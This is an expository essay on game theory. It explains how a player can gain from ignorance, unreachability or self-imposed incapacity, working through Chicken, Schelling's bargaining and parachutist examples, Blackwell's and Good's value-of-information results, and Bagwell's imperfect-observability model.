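# Strategic Advantage from Ignorance, Unreachability and Self-Imposed Incapacity

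## Why more knowledge and more options cannot hurt a lone decision-maker but can hurt a player in a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A few of its results show that a player can sometimes do better by having fewer options, being unable to receive other people's messages, or knowing less, because the other players notice the handicap and change what they do. A competent person who decides alone never gains from such a handicap.

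The difference is whether the surroundings react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of someone kicking a rock down a hill, who needs to consider only the rock's mass, the slope and their own foot. Someone kicking a person down the hill must also consider that the person may see the kick coming and step aside, or retaliate afterwards.

### A game of Chicken

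Two drivers, Row and Column, race towards each other on a narrow road. Each must either swerve or go straight. They are the *players*. A *strategy* is a full plan of what a player will do in every situation that might come up; when both drivers choose at once, it is simply "swerve" or "straight". A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, and higher is better. In the game of Chicken, with Row's payoff first in each pair, the numbers are:

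| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver would most like to go straight while the other gives way, and a crash is the worst result for both.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, since either could get 4 instead of 3 by going straight. Row going straight while Column swerves is an equilibrium, because Row would drop from 4 to 3 by swerving and Column would drop from 2 to 0 by going straight. The reverse, with Column going straight and Row swerving, is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, swerving yields 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 8/3 on average and going straight yields 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, so neither driver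 can gain by changing strategy. The drivers crash with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

Suppose Row loses the option to swerve, for example because Row's steering wheel has come off, and Column can see this. Column now gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so Column swerves and Row gets 4, the best payoff in the table. Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* how Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made this kind of commitment central to the subject.

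Row's gain depends on which equilibrium the drivers would have played with the wheel on, since Row could have ended up with 4, 2 or 8/3. The usual defence of Nash equilibrium, which Myerson sets out, is that the players could not all believe a forecast that was not an equilibrium, because at least one of them would then have a reason to do something else. That rules out many forecasts, but it does not pick one equilibrium when there are several. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point out that any before-and-after comparison of games has this problem, because the answer may depend on which equilibrium is chosen for each game.

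The ambiguity disappears if Column chooses first and Row sees the choice before acting. Row might announce beforehand, "I am going straight whatever you do." If Column believes this and swerves, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is empty, because if Column went straight anyway, Row would get 2 from swerving and 0 from going straight, and so would swerve. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point of the game onward, which rules out empty threats. We can find it here by working backwards. Row will swerve if Column goes straight and go straight if Column swerves, so Column expects 4 from going straight and 2 from swerving. Column therefore goes straight, and Row gets 2. If Row's wheel is visibly missing before Column chooses, the same reasoning leads Column to swerve, and Row gets 4. Each game has only one subgame-perfect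 outcome, and losing the option to swerve doubles Row's payoff.

All of this depends on what each driver knows. If Column has not noticed that Row's wheel is missing, Column may go straight, and both drivers will crash. Row therefore has reason to throw the wheel away only if Row expects Column to notice. Game theorists usually make the much stronger assumption that the options and payoffs are *common knowledge*: everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Row's trick requires only the first few of these levels of knowledge.

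### Deciding alone

A driver alone on the road, with Column absent, must choose between a mountain pass and a valley road. The pass is worth 10 if it is clear and 0 if snow has blocked it, and the driver thinks the two equally likely. The valley road is worth 6 either way. An *expected-utility maximiser*, someone who weights each payoff by its probability and picks the action with the highest total, compares 5 for the pass with 6 for the valley and takes the valley.

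Suppose the driver first hears a free, reliable road report. Half the time it is "clear" and the driver takes the pass for 10; half the time it is "blocked" and the driver takes the valley for 6. The average is 8, compared with 6 without the report, so the report is worth 2. If the report is right only 80% of the time, the pass is worth 8 after "clear", and the driver still takes the valley after "blocked". The average is then 7 and the report is worth 1. At 60% accuracy, the pass is worth 6 after "clear", the same as the valley, so the report is worth nothing. At a lower accuracy, such as 55%, the driver ignores the report, takes the valley and still gets 6.

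The value of the report shrinks to zero and stops there. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that this holds in general: in Bertschinger and colleagues' summary, adding noise to an observation can never raise the expected payoff of a lone decision-maker of this kind. Write p(s) for the probability of state s, and u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in that state. Without the report, the best the driver can do is

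V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s).

With a report x that arrives before the choice, it is

V₁ = Σₓ p(x) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | x) u(a, s).

Let a* be the best action without the report. After any report, a* is still available, so the best action then does at least as well as a*. Leonard Savage, quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, made the same argument: "the person is free to ignore the observation." Averaged over the reports, a* brings exactly V₀, so V₁ is at least V₀. V₁ is higher only if, after some report, another action is better for the driver than a*.

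Philosophers tend to credit the theorem to I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967, but Frank Ramsey already had the result in an unpublished note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

More options cannot hurt a lone decision-maker either, because the best of the original options is still available when others are added. If the driver can also take a train worth a certain 7, the payoff without a report rises from 6 to 7. Adding a footpath worth 3 changes nothing, because the driver can ignore it.

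The two arguments are the same, because knowing more means having more strategies. Without a report the driver has two strategies, pass or valley. With a two-valued report there are four, because the driver can now also take the pass only on "clear" or, perversely, only on "blocked". Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved a converse. Whenever some players have more strategies in one game than in another, there are two games of incomplete information, with the same strategies and payoffs as the original two, in which the players with more strategies are the ones who know more.

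Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker's preferences will stay the same, that they will choose the best action when the time comes, and that they will revise their beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule of probability. Someone with weak self-control fails the second condition, and may be better off not knowing that there is cake in the house. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, drops the third assumption and shows that expected-utility maximisers who are unsure how they will update can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information.

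Other exceptions come from replacing expected utility with a different decision rule. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem does not carry over to people whose beliefs are ranges instead of single probabilities. Wheeler, for example, would put Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup anywhere from 10% to 90%. Suppose he is about to bet on a fair coin, already tossed but hidden, and someone offers to tell him whether exactly one of the statements "heads" and "Germany will win" is true. Either answer would make heads equivalent to Germany winning or to Germany not winning, so his probability for heads would widen from 50% to the same 10–90% range. If he accepts only bets that look good across the whole range, he will now refuse a favourable bet on the coin that he would have taken before.

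These exceptions are real, but the effect differs from the one in Chicken. The cake-eater and the bettor gain from ignorance even if nobody else knows about it, whereas Row, who has perfect self-control and makes no arithmetic errors, gains nothing from a missing steering wheel unless Column notices it.

### Where the argument breaks

The "free to ignore" argument can fail once there is a second player, but it still holds if that player doesn't know about the extra information and so doesn't respond to it. In the version of Chicken where both drivers choose at once, each swerves with probability 2/3, and the game is worth 8/3 to Row. Suppose Row now has a hidden camera that reveals Column's choice just before Row has to choose. Column doesn't know about the camera and still swerves with probability 2/3. Row goes straight when Column swerves and swerves when Column goes straight, which raises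 Row's average payoff to 4 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 10/3, consistent with the theorem.

If Column learns about the camera before choosing, Column goes straight, confident that Row will see this and swerve, and Row gets 2. Row has the same camera and uses it in the same way; the only difference is that Column knows about it. Ignoring the camera would help Row only if Column expected Row to do so, and Column has no reason to, because Row does better by swerving once Column is heading straight. Bertschinger and colleagues make the same point about a firm that sees its rival's production decision and cannot credibly behave as though it had not.

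That step fails because the theorem holds the rest of the world fixed while the decision-maker's knowledge changes. Snow falls on the pass with the same probability whether or not the driver owns a radio. But Column's behaviour, which is part of the state of the world for Row, depends on what Column thinks Row knows and can do. Wheeler calls the missing condition act-state independence, and illustrates its failure with a game of Martin Osborne's in which learning the true state lowers a player's payoff from 2 to at most 1.5.

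In *The Positive Value of Information* (1991), Abraham Neyman objected to describing this as harm done by information. He argued that the usual comparison is between two different games, one with an uninformed player and one with an informed player. If both situations are part of one larger game, and the only change is that one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium. The camera example is consistent with this, since Row lost nothing until Column learned of the camera. But the objection mostly moves the harm to an earlier decision. A player who has to decide in full view of the others whether to look is choosing between Neyman's two games, and may sensibly choose not to look.

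In some games, extra knowledge and options cannot hurt a player. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, confirm that more information cannot hurt the player who gets it in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player in such a game can guarantee a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so the opponent cannot take that payoff away by reacting to the player's new knowledge or options. More information is also harmless when the players' interests coincide closely enough. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, in *Positive value of information in games*, describe a general class of games in which it benefits everybody. Chicken lies between these two cases. Column wants to beat Row but wants even more to avoid a crash, so Row's missing wheel gives Column a reason to swerve.

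### Three handicaps and the evidence about them

Three handicaps are worth distinguishing, although Gossner's result formally connects some of them. Row has a *self-imposed incapacity* if Row has arranged to be unable to swerve. *Unreachability* means that Row cannot receive, for example, a radio message in which Column announces that Column's own wheel is gone. If Column knows that the message cannot arrive, Column has less reason to throw the wheel away. *Strategic ignorance* means that Row declines to look at what Column is doing because looking would change Column's behaviour for the worse. A missed message is also a piece of missing knowledge, so the boundary between the last two is not sharp, but unreachability concerns what others can do to a player and ignorance concerns what the player can act on. The handicaps also differ in how easily others can verify them, since Column can see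 that a steering wheel is missing but would find it much harder to see that Row does not know something.

A theorist can use a model to prove that a handicap could benefit a player and to find when it stops doing so, but showing that people behave as the model assumes requires a different kind of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have traditionally treated equilibria as tools for analysis rather than as predictions of what anyone will observe.

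Experimenters can test whether knowledge hurts a player by keeping the payoffs the same, changing only what one player knows, and observing how the other responds. Jamison and Karlan used a game equivalent to price competition between two firms, in which the only equilibrium has both firms charging cost and earning nothing. They tested whether information made players worse off, and then whether players wanted it anyway, which could be a mistake or could reflect something they cared about besides money. Laboratory experiments tend to leave out the problem of proving ignorance. The experimenter can announce that Row does not know, and Column has good reason to believe it, whereas outside the laboratory Row would have to find a way to convince Column.

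Legal rules and historical episodes involve stakes that no experimenter could offer, but they reintroduce that problem. They can show that people deliberately gave up options and how they convinced others that they had. They are much weaker evidence that the handicap caused the result. We can't observe how the same battle would have gone if the commander hadn't burned his boats, and commanders who burned theirs and lost may be missing from the historical record.

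## Models of giving up options

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and a seller who knows this but would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale. If the buyer announces a limit of $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe it, because the buyer would still come out ahead at $19,000. The buyer can make the limit real by making an enforceable bet with a third party, in full view of the seller, to pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. If the house appeals to the buyer because it is close to work, the buyer could also move the business away until the house was worth only $16,000, but there would be no profit in that.

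At any price P above $16,000, the buyer now ends up with 20,000 − P − 5,000, a loss of more than $1,000, and so prefers to walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Unless the seller refuses out of spite, the buyer gains $4,000 and never pays the forfeit.

A smaller bet could backfire. With a forfeit of $3,000, the buyer would still agree to any price below $17,000. A seller who makes the final offer could ask for $16,900, and the buyer would be left with $100 after paying the forfeit. To rule out every price above $16,000, the forfeit has to be at least $4,000.

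Schelling (1960) generalised the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his account, a player commits by visibly and irreversibly reducing some of their own payoffs, which makes some later choice impossible or so unattractive that the player will not make it. Commitment is one kind of *strategic move*, an action taken before or during a game that changes its options, payoffs, information or order of play to influence what others choose.

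Schelling admitted that the bet is artificial, but his essay also gives more familiar examples. Union leaders who want $2 and expect management to offer $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. The leaders would then lose their own positions if they settled for less. A government's negotiators can point to a law that binds them, when the legislature will not reconvene in time to change it. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone used such a tactic on purpose, by instinct or by accident.

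### How large the penalty must be

In the version of Chicken where Column chooses first and Row sees the choice, Row gets only 2. Suppose Row can first attach a penalty d to swerving, and Column sees this:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3 − d, 3 | 2 − d, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Column goes straight, Row gets 2 − d by swerving, where d is the penalty for swerving, and 0 by going straight. With a penalty of 1, Row would still swerve, so Column goes straight and Row gets 1 instead of 2. With a penalty of 3, Row would rather crash than swerve, so Column swerves and Row gets 4. The penalty makes Column swerve only if it exceeds 2, and Row then never incurs it. Schelling's example of a limited penalty happens to have the same threshold. He noted that below it, the commitment is simply a loss that Row would impose on himself.

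A penalty that is too small can do even more harm when both drivers choose at once. In the equilibrium where both randomise, a penalty of 1 lowers the probability that Column swerves from two thirds to one third, and Row's average payoff from 8/3 to 4/3. A penalty above 2 makes going straight better for Row whatever Column does, so the only remaining equilibrium is the one where Column swerves.

The two players may need penalties of different sizes. In another of Schelling's examples, Row's threat requires a penalty of at least 3 and Column's requires at least 4. If the only penalty available lies between 3 and 4, Row wins, because Column cannot arrange a large enough penalty for itself.

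Luce and Raiffa, who wrote a leading textbook of the 1950s, held that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the threatened party more than the threatener. Schelling disagreed, and the Chicken table supports him. Suppose a crash would be worth −100 to Row and only −1 to Column. Row would now need a penalty above 102, but once it was in place, Column would get 2 by swerving and −1 by crashing. Column would therefore swerve, even though Row would suffer far more in a crash.

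The severity of a crash matters once mistakes are possible, as Schelling conceded. If Column goes straight by mistake with probability ε, a committed Row expects 4(1 − ε) with the original payoffs, which is more than the uncommitted payoff of 2 if ε is below 1/2. If a crash is worth −100 to Row, Row expects 4(1 − ε) − 100ε, and committing is better only if ε is below 1/52, or about 2%.

Because commitments work by changing payoffs, a player can also gain by *raising* the other player's payoffs. Schelling describes a game in which Row moves first and, with rational play, gets 1 while Column gets 10. Suppose that before play begins, Row guarantees to pay Column 2 if a particular outcome occurs. The guarantee gives Column a reason to respond favourably to an opening move that was otherwise too risky for Row. Row now gets 8 and Column gets 3, so Column would be much better off if Row could not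 promise the money.

### Burning the bridge

A large enough penalty on an option has the same effect as removing it. Schelling described a firm commitment as a penalty of infinite, or at least superfluous, size on every action except the one the player is committed to. In Chicken, Column swerves and Row gets 4 whether Row faces a penalty of 3 for swerving, faces a penalty of 3 million, or has no steering wheel.

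An army that burns the bridge behind it gives up the option of retreat. An enemy that expects the army to retreat when attacked has a reason to attack. If retreat is impossible, the enemy must either fight or withdraw, and may withdraw. Cortés and other commanders famously cut off their own retreat, but the model needs only the payoffs of Chicken, with "retreat" in place of "swerve".

Giving up the option to swerve helps Row only if Column wants to avoid a crash. Suppose Column gets 3 from a crash instead of 0, like an enemy who would rather fight than withdraw. Column then goes straight whether or not Row can swerve, so Row gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by swerving.

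A penalty is safer than a missing option, even when both would lead the opponent to behave in the same way. A driver who faces a penalty of 3 for swerving and then discovers that a crash would be worth −10 can still swerve and finish with −1, whereas a driver with no steering wheel cannot swerve. However, other people can sometimes cancel a penalty, as the discussion of the bet below shows, while nobody can cancel the loss of a bridge.

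### Handing the decision to someone else

A player can also give up the decision itself. In the following example from Schelling, Column chooses between I and II, and someone on Row's side then chooses between i and ii. The payoffs are those of Row, Column and an agent, in that order:

| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| **i** | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| **ii** | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

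If Row moves second, Row will answer I with i and II with ii. Column therefore expects 3 from I and 5 from II, so Column chooses II and Row gets 1.

If Row has irrevocably handed the choice to the agent, Column has to consider the agent's payoffs instead of Row's. The agent prefers i in both columns, getting 2 instead of 1 in column I and 1 instead of 0 in column II. Column now expects 3 from I and 2 from II, so Column chooses I and Row gets 5. Even if Row has to pay the agent's 2, Row keeps 3, which is still better than 1.

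The agent is useful because it wants something different from Row. If Column chose II, Row would be tempted to answer with ii, but the agent would not. Schelling's 1956 essay gives the example of a car insurer, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than its customer can because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. An agent with the same preferences can also help, by carrying instructions it cannot change. A buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months is in much the same position as the buyer who made the bet.

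Schelling also gives the example of extortionists who hire thugs and sadists because nobody doubts they would carry out a threat. In another of his examples, some strategists of the 1950s proposed giving nuclear weapons to European governments, arguing that an enemy might think them less hesitant than the United States in certain situations.

The same reasoning supports Schelling's claim that it can be rational to destroy one's own rationality. In the sequential version of Chicken, if Column could see that Row had lost the ability to prefer 2 to 0 and would go straight regardless, Column would swerve. Schelling's example is a man who comes to the door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because he then looks irrational enough to carry out the threat.

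Row can rationally decide to give up rationality, because Row expects a higher payoff from doing so. Driving into a crash later would be irrational, but Row expects that never to happen. Row may have trouble convincing Column that the change is real, since Column knows that a sane driver would also have a reason to redden their eyes. The change also has to be limited. A driver who can no longer compare payoffs at all will go straight at the next driver too, even one who cannot swerve because their steering wheel has come off.

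### When both players can commit

The ability to give up an option is itself an option. Schelling showed that a theorist can write the decision to commit into a game as an ordinary first move, although the tables soon become unmanageable. His two-by-two example grew to twelve rows and eight columns. A Row who can throw away the steering wheel has more strategies than a Row who cannot, which helps Row if Column lacks the same ability.

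Suppose that both drivers have it. They decide at the same moment whether to throw away their wheels, see what the other has done, and then drive. If only one wheel is gone, that driver gets 4 and the other swerves for 2. If both are gone, the cars crash. If both drivers keep their wheels, they play ordinary Chicken. Let us assume that they then play the equilibrium in which both randomise, which is worth 8/3 to each:

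| | Column keeps the wheel | Column throws it away |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps the wheel** | 8/3, 8/3 | 2, 4 |
| **Row throws it away** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken, played one step earlier. It again has two equilibria in which one driver commits and the other does not. In the third, each driver commits with a probability p that makes committing and keeping the wheel equally good for the other. Committing yields 4(1 − p) on average and keeping the wheel yields 2p + (8/3)(1 − p), so p = 0.4.

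Both drivers are then committed 16% of the time, and each expects 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is less than the 8/3 (about 2.67) they would have expected if nobody could commit. The total risk of a crash also rises from 11% to 20%, because the drivers crash whenever both are committed and in a ninth of the 36% of encounters where both keep their wheels.

Adding more opportunities to commit reduces the drivers' payoffs further. If the drivers have one more chance to commit simultaneously before this one, the same calculation gives each of them 2.22, and adding another chance before that lowers the figure to 2.12. As more chances are added, the figure approaches 2, which is what a driver can get by always giving way.

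These figures assume that the drivers cannot tell who should go first. If a convention or an accident of timing lets one driver commit visibly before the other, that driver gets 4 and there is no crash. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. In face-to-face bargaining there, the first person to add those words to an offer wins. Each side therefore has a reason to hurry, and the same race could arise between artificial agents.

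Bargaining by post changes the result. Suppose a buyer signs a binding letter offering at most $16,000 while the seller's binding letter demanding $19,000 is already on its way. Neither can accept the other's price, so there is no sale, although both would have preferred a sale at any price in between.

Negotiators who foresee this danger may prefer that neither side be able to commit. Schelling noted that they may agree to bargain in secret, since a negotiator who stakes a reputation on holding firm needs an audience that will notice a retreat. This agreement takes an option away from both of them. The drivers would benefit from a similar one. If they could jointly weld their steering wheels in place so that neither wheel could be removed, each driver would again expect a payoff of 8/3.

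### Buying off the third party

Schelling himself pointed out a weakness in the house buyer's bet. The third party collects $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, so if the bet works as intended, the third party gets nothing. The seller can therefore offer the third party, say, $100 to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell the house for $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party does better to take the $100, which ends the buyer's commitment.

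Schelling argued that most contractual commitments impose a "transfer cost" rather than a "real cost", because the forfeit would move money from one person to another without destroying anything. If everyone with a stake in the matter can be brought into the negotiation, they can agree to cancel the transfer. Such an agreement can't reverse the burning of a bridge, because no one holds the lost option and could be paid to return it.

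The same problem affects the agent in the table above. Suppose Column chooses II anyway and then offers the agent 1.5 to answer with ii. The agent accepts, because 1.5 is more than the 1 it would otherwise get. Column keeps 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, which is more than the 3 available from choosing I, and Row is back to 1.

Row might even undo the arrangement without Column's help, by paying the agent. Once Column has chosen II, Row gets −1 from i and 1 from ii, while the agent loses only 1 by switching to ii, so Row can afford to pay the agent to switch. If Column foresees this, Column will choose II from the start. This is why Schelling required the handover to be irrevocable, but that requirement assumes that much of the difficulty has already been solved.

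One of his replies was that the buyer could make many bets. If the buyer makes twenty bets of $250 with different people, a seller who wants $19,000 has to get at least sixteen of them cancelled, because the buyer gains only $1,000 at that price, enough to cover four lost bets. Each bettor might settle for very little, but finding and dealing with them all takes the seller real effort.

He also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such claims and would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such a firm would refuse the seller's $100 because accepting it would drive away future customers. The buyer would still be relying on a commitment, now the firm's instead of the buyer's own, but the firm has more reason to keep it because it has many later deals at stake, while the buyer may never buy another house. The objection is therefore strongest against a one-off contract with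 a single counterparty who is easy to reach, and it is weak against the physical removal of an option.

### When the other player may misread the commitment

An irreversible commitment may still fail if the other player might not see it correctly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that any chance of error, however small, could eliminate the advantage of moving first.

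In his example a leader chooses S or C, and then a follower chooses S or C. The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists who modelled competition between firms. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader chooses C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, getting 6 rather than 5 if the follower chooses S and 4 rather than 3 if the follower chooses C. The follower expects this and also chooses C, so both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the follower matches it, getting 2 rather than 1 after S and 4 rather than 3 after C. The leader therefore chooses S and gets 5, so being seen to move first gains the leader 1.

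Now suppose that the follower sees only a signal, "s" or "c", which is correct 99% of the time. The leader can't choose S in an equilibrium in *pure strategies*, where nobody randomises. In such an equilibrium, the follower would know that the leader's strategy was S, attribute any "c" to the 1% error, and choose S after either signal. The leader could then get 6 instead of 5 by secretly choosing C.

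If the leader's strategy is C, the follower treats any "s" as an error and always chooses C, so the leader can do no better than C. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and both players get 4, as if the leader had not moved first. The argument does not depend on the 99% figure and holds even if the signal is wrong only one time in a million. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, state the general result that if the follower always has a single best response, the pure-strategy equilibria with noise are exactly those of the game in which both players choose at once.

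Bagwell's conclusion is hard to believe, and the most doubtful part seems to be that the follower ignores the evidence entirely. The follower does this because someone already certain of the leader's strategy learns nothing from the signal. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding randomised strategies. When the leader randomises, the signal is informative again, and they found an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation.

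Suppose the signal is wrong with probability ε, and the leader chooses S with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε. A "c" can arise because the leader chose S and the signal was wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)ε, or because the leader chose C and the signal was right, which has probability ε(1 − ε). These probabilities are equal, so a follower who sees "c" thinks S and C equally likely and expects a payoff of 2.5 from either response. After "s", the follower chooses S because the leader has almost certainly chosen S.

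The follower is willing to randomise after "c", and in equilibrium chooses S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), which is about 0.49 when ε is 0.01. If the leader chooses S, the follower responds with S 99.5% of the time, and the leader expects 3 + 2 × 0.995 = 4.99. If the leader chooses C, the follower responds with S 49.5% of the time, and the leader expects 4 + 2 × 0.495 = 4.99. The leader is therefore also willing to randomise, and keeps nearly the whole advantage of moving first. As ε falls to zero, the leader's payoff approaches 5.

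Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed every equilibrium of this game with a signal that is 99% accurate. There are three: the pure one, the one just described, and one in which the leader rarely chooses S and gets about 4.01. The favourable equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time, and even at 75% it gives the leader 4.5.

The dispute is therefore about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory for choosing between equilibria selects the favourable one. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) instead asked where players might end up through learning or evolution, and found that almost all the processes they studied allow the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage. Both approaches seem reasonable, and they do not settle the matter. The favourable equilibrium is also rather delicate, because the leader's behaviour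 depends on the follower choosing S with a probability of 0.49 after a "c", and the follower has no positive reason to prefer that probability to 0.3 or 0.7. In Huck and Müller's laboratory, experienced players mostly behaved as if the leader had kept the advantage.

Results for other games are mixed too. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small. Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) replaced the noise with a small cost of looking. They found that in many standard games, including common models of competition between firms, the leader then does no better than if nobody could look, but that commitment regains its value if players are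 less than fully rational. That makes sense because a follower has more reason to check on a leader who sometimes makes mistakes.

Chicken is less vulnerable to noise than Bagwell's game. Bagwell's leader has to commit to S, which the leader would never choose if nobody were watching. In Chicken, "Row goes straight, Column swerves" is an equilibrium even when the drivers choose at once, and it remains one when the signal is unreliable. The same is true of "Row swerves, Column goes straight". If Column is confident that Row will swerve, Column will dismiss a report that Row has thrown away the steering wheel as one of the rare errors and go straight. If Row really has thrown it away, they will crash.

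## Models of being unable to receive messages

An *unreachable* player, such as a driver whose radio is dead, is harder to intimidate if the other side knows that its messages won't get through. In Schelling's book, destroying communication is a separate strategic move, alongside threats and promises.

### Bargaining by letter

Suppose the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and $16,000 to the seller, and they will meet on Friday to complete the sale. Until then, each can post a letter that commits its writer to a price as soon as it is signed. If the letters cross, there is no sale. The seller knows that the buyer is spending the week in a cabin where the postman collects letters but does not deliver any.

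If a buyer values a house at $20,000, a letter from the seller demanding $19,000 would normally stop the buyer from committing to $16,000, because gaining $1,000 is better than losing the house, but the letter has no effect if the buyer never reads it. Schelling's 1956 essay concludes that the unreachable party may well have the advantage. The seller can't deter the buyer from committing, so the seller can be sure of avoiding a deadlock only by not committing to a price.

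But the buyer can no longer infer from an empty letterbox that the seller hasn't signed. Suppose they would agree on $18,000 if neither had committed, and the buyer thinks the seller has committed to $19,000 with probability p. Signing a letter for $16,000 brings the buyer 4,000(1 − p) on average, and not signing brings 1,000p + 2,000(1 − p), so signing is better only if p is below 2/3. A buyer who is convinced that this seller always signs early will not sign, and a seller who foresees that will sign. The cabin therefore stops the seller from winning just by being first, but it does not guarantee that the buyer will win.

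Schelling deals with this problem by having the buyer pretend not to know that the post isn't arriving. A buyer who thought deliveries were normal would take the empty letterbox as a sign that the seller had not committed, and would sign without hesitation. The seller, fearing this unwitting commitment, then has more reason to hold back. The pretence looks hard to arrange, though, because the seller has to find out that letters are not reaching the cabin and also believe that the buyer hasn't noticed. The buyer can't write to explain this.

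Genuine ignorance of how the other side commits can have the same effect. In the culture where "cross my heart" binds the speaker, a foreigner might hear the words and not realise they meant anything. A seller who knows this can still say the words, but has to expect the foreigner to go ahead and make their own commitment.

A negotiator who sends an agent with instructions the agent cannot change also relies on being unreachable, in this case by their own agent. A buyer might send a messenger with a final offer and then stay too far away to be consulted before the deadline.

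### The parachutists

In another of Schelling's examples, two people have parachuted into an area and must meet quickly to be rescued. Each has a map, but neither knows where the other landed. In the basic version they cannot communicate, so each has to guess where the other will go. Schelling then supposes that they dislike walking, so each would prefer to meet close to their own landing place. He observes that it may be best to have a radio that can send messages but not receive them. Its owner can announce a position, explain that the receiver does not work and promise to wait there, and the other parachutist cannot make a counter-offer.

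Schelling's version has no payoffs, but suppose that meeting is worth 10 to each parachutist and that the walking costs 6 in total. If both radios work, they split the walk and each gets 7. If only Row's receiver is broken, Column does all the walking, so Row gets 10 and Column gets 4. If both receivers are broken, each waits for the other and both get 0:

| | Column's receiver works | Column's receiver is broken |
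|---|---|---|
| **Row's receiver works** | 7, 7 | 4, 10 |
| **Row's receiver is broken** | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |

If the parachutists can break their receivers on purpose, they are playing a game of Chicken, in which each would like to be the only one with a broken receiver. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each breaks the receiver with probability 3/7 and has an expected payoff of about 5.7, less than the 7 each would get if the receivers could not be broken. About 18% of the time, both break their receivers and nobody is rescued. They may take a long time to discover the mistake, because each has announced a position, heard no objection and concluded that the other is on the way.

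Because Row's receiver is broken, Row can't hear Column's arguments and doesn't know where Column is, so Row couldn't walk to Column even if Row wanted to. If the receiver worked, Row could still say "I'm staying here", but Column could reply "so am I" and give a position, and Row would then have a reason to start walking.

Schelling tested a version of this with a questionnaire. One parachutist knew where the other was, the other did not know where the first was, and both were aware of this. Most respondents in the uninformed role chose to stay where they were, and nearly all in the informed role chose to walk the whole way. The test was informal, the choices were hypothetical, and he reported no figures for this version, but the answers fit the model.

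Breaking the receiver backfires if the walk is too long. Suppose the whole walk lowers the parachutists' payoffs by 12 in total. If they shared it equally, each would get 10 − 6 = 4, but neither would walk the whole way alone, since that would leave the walker with 10 − 12 = −2. A parachutist who breaks the receiver therefore gets 0 instead of 4.

The other parachutist also has to believe that the receiver is broken, and a parachutist whose receiver works has a reason to lie about it. Suppose Column thinks that Row's receiver is broken with probability r, and that a bluffing Row would agree to share the walk if Column refused to move. Column gets 4 by walking and 7(1 − r) on average by refusing, so Column should walk if r is above 3/7. Row's claim therefore doesn't have to be especially convincing, so a parachutist who lies well enough doesn't need to damage the radio.

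### A threat that may not arrive

Suppose an extortionist is considering sending a threat that would make the victim hand over 8. The message arrives with probability q. If it doesn't, the victim does not pay, and the extortionist, who is already committed, has to carry out the threat. This costs the extortionist 2 and the victim 20.

Write G for what the extortionist gains if the threat arrives and c for the cost of carrying it out. The threat is worth making if

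qG − (1 − q)c > 0, or q > c/(G + c).

With G = 8 and c = 2, the threshold is 2/10 = 0.2, so the extortionist will make the threat only if the message has more than a 20% chance of arriving.

| Chance that the message arrives | Extortionist's average payoff from threatening | Does the extortionist threaten? | Victim's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | yes | −8 |
| 60% | 4 | yes | −12.8 |
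| 30% | 1 | yes | −16.4 |
| 10% | −1 | no | 0 |

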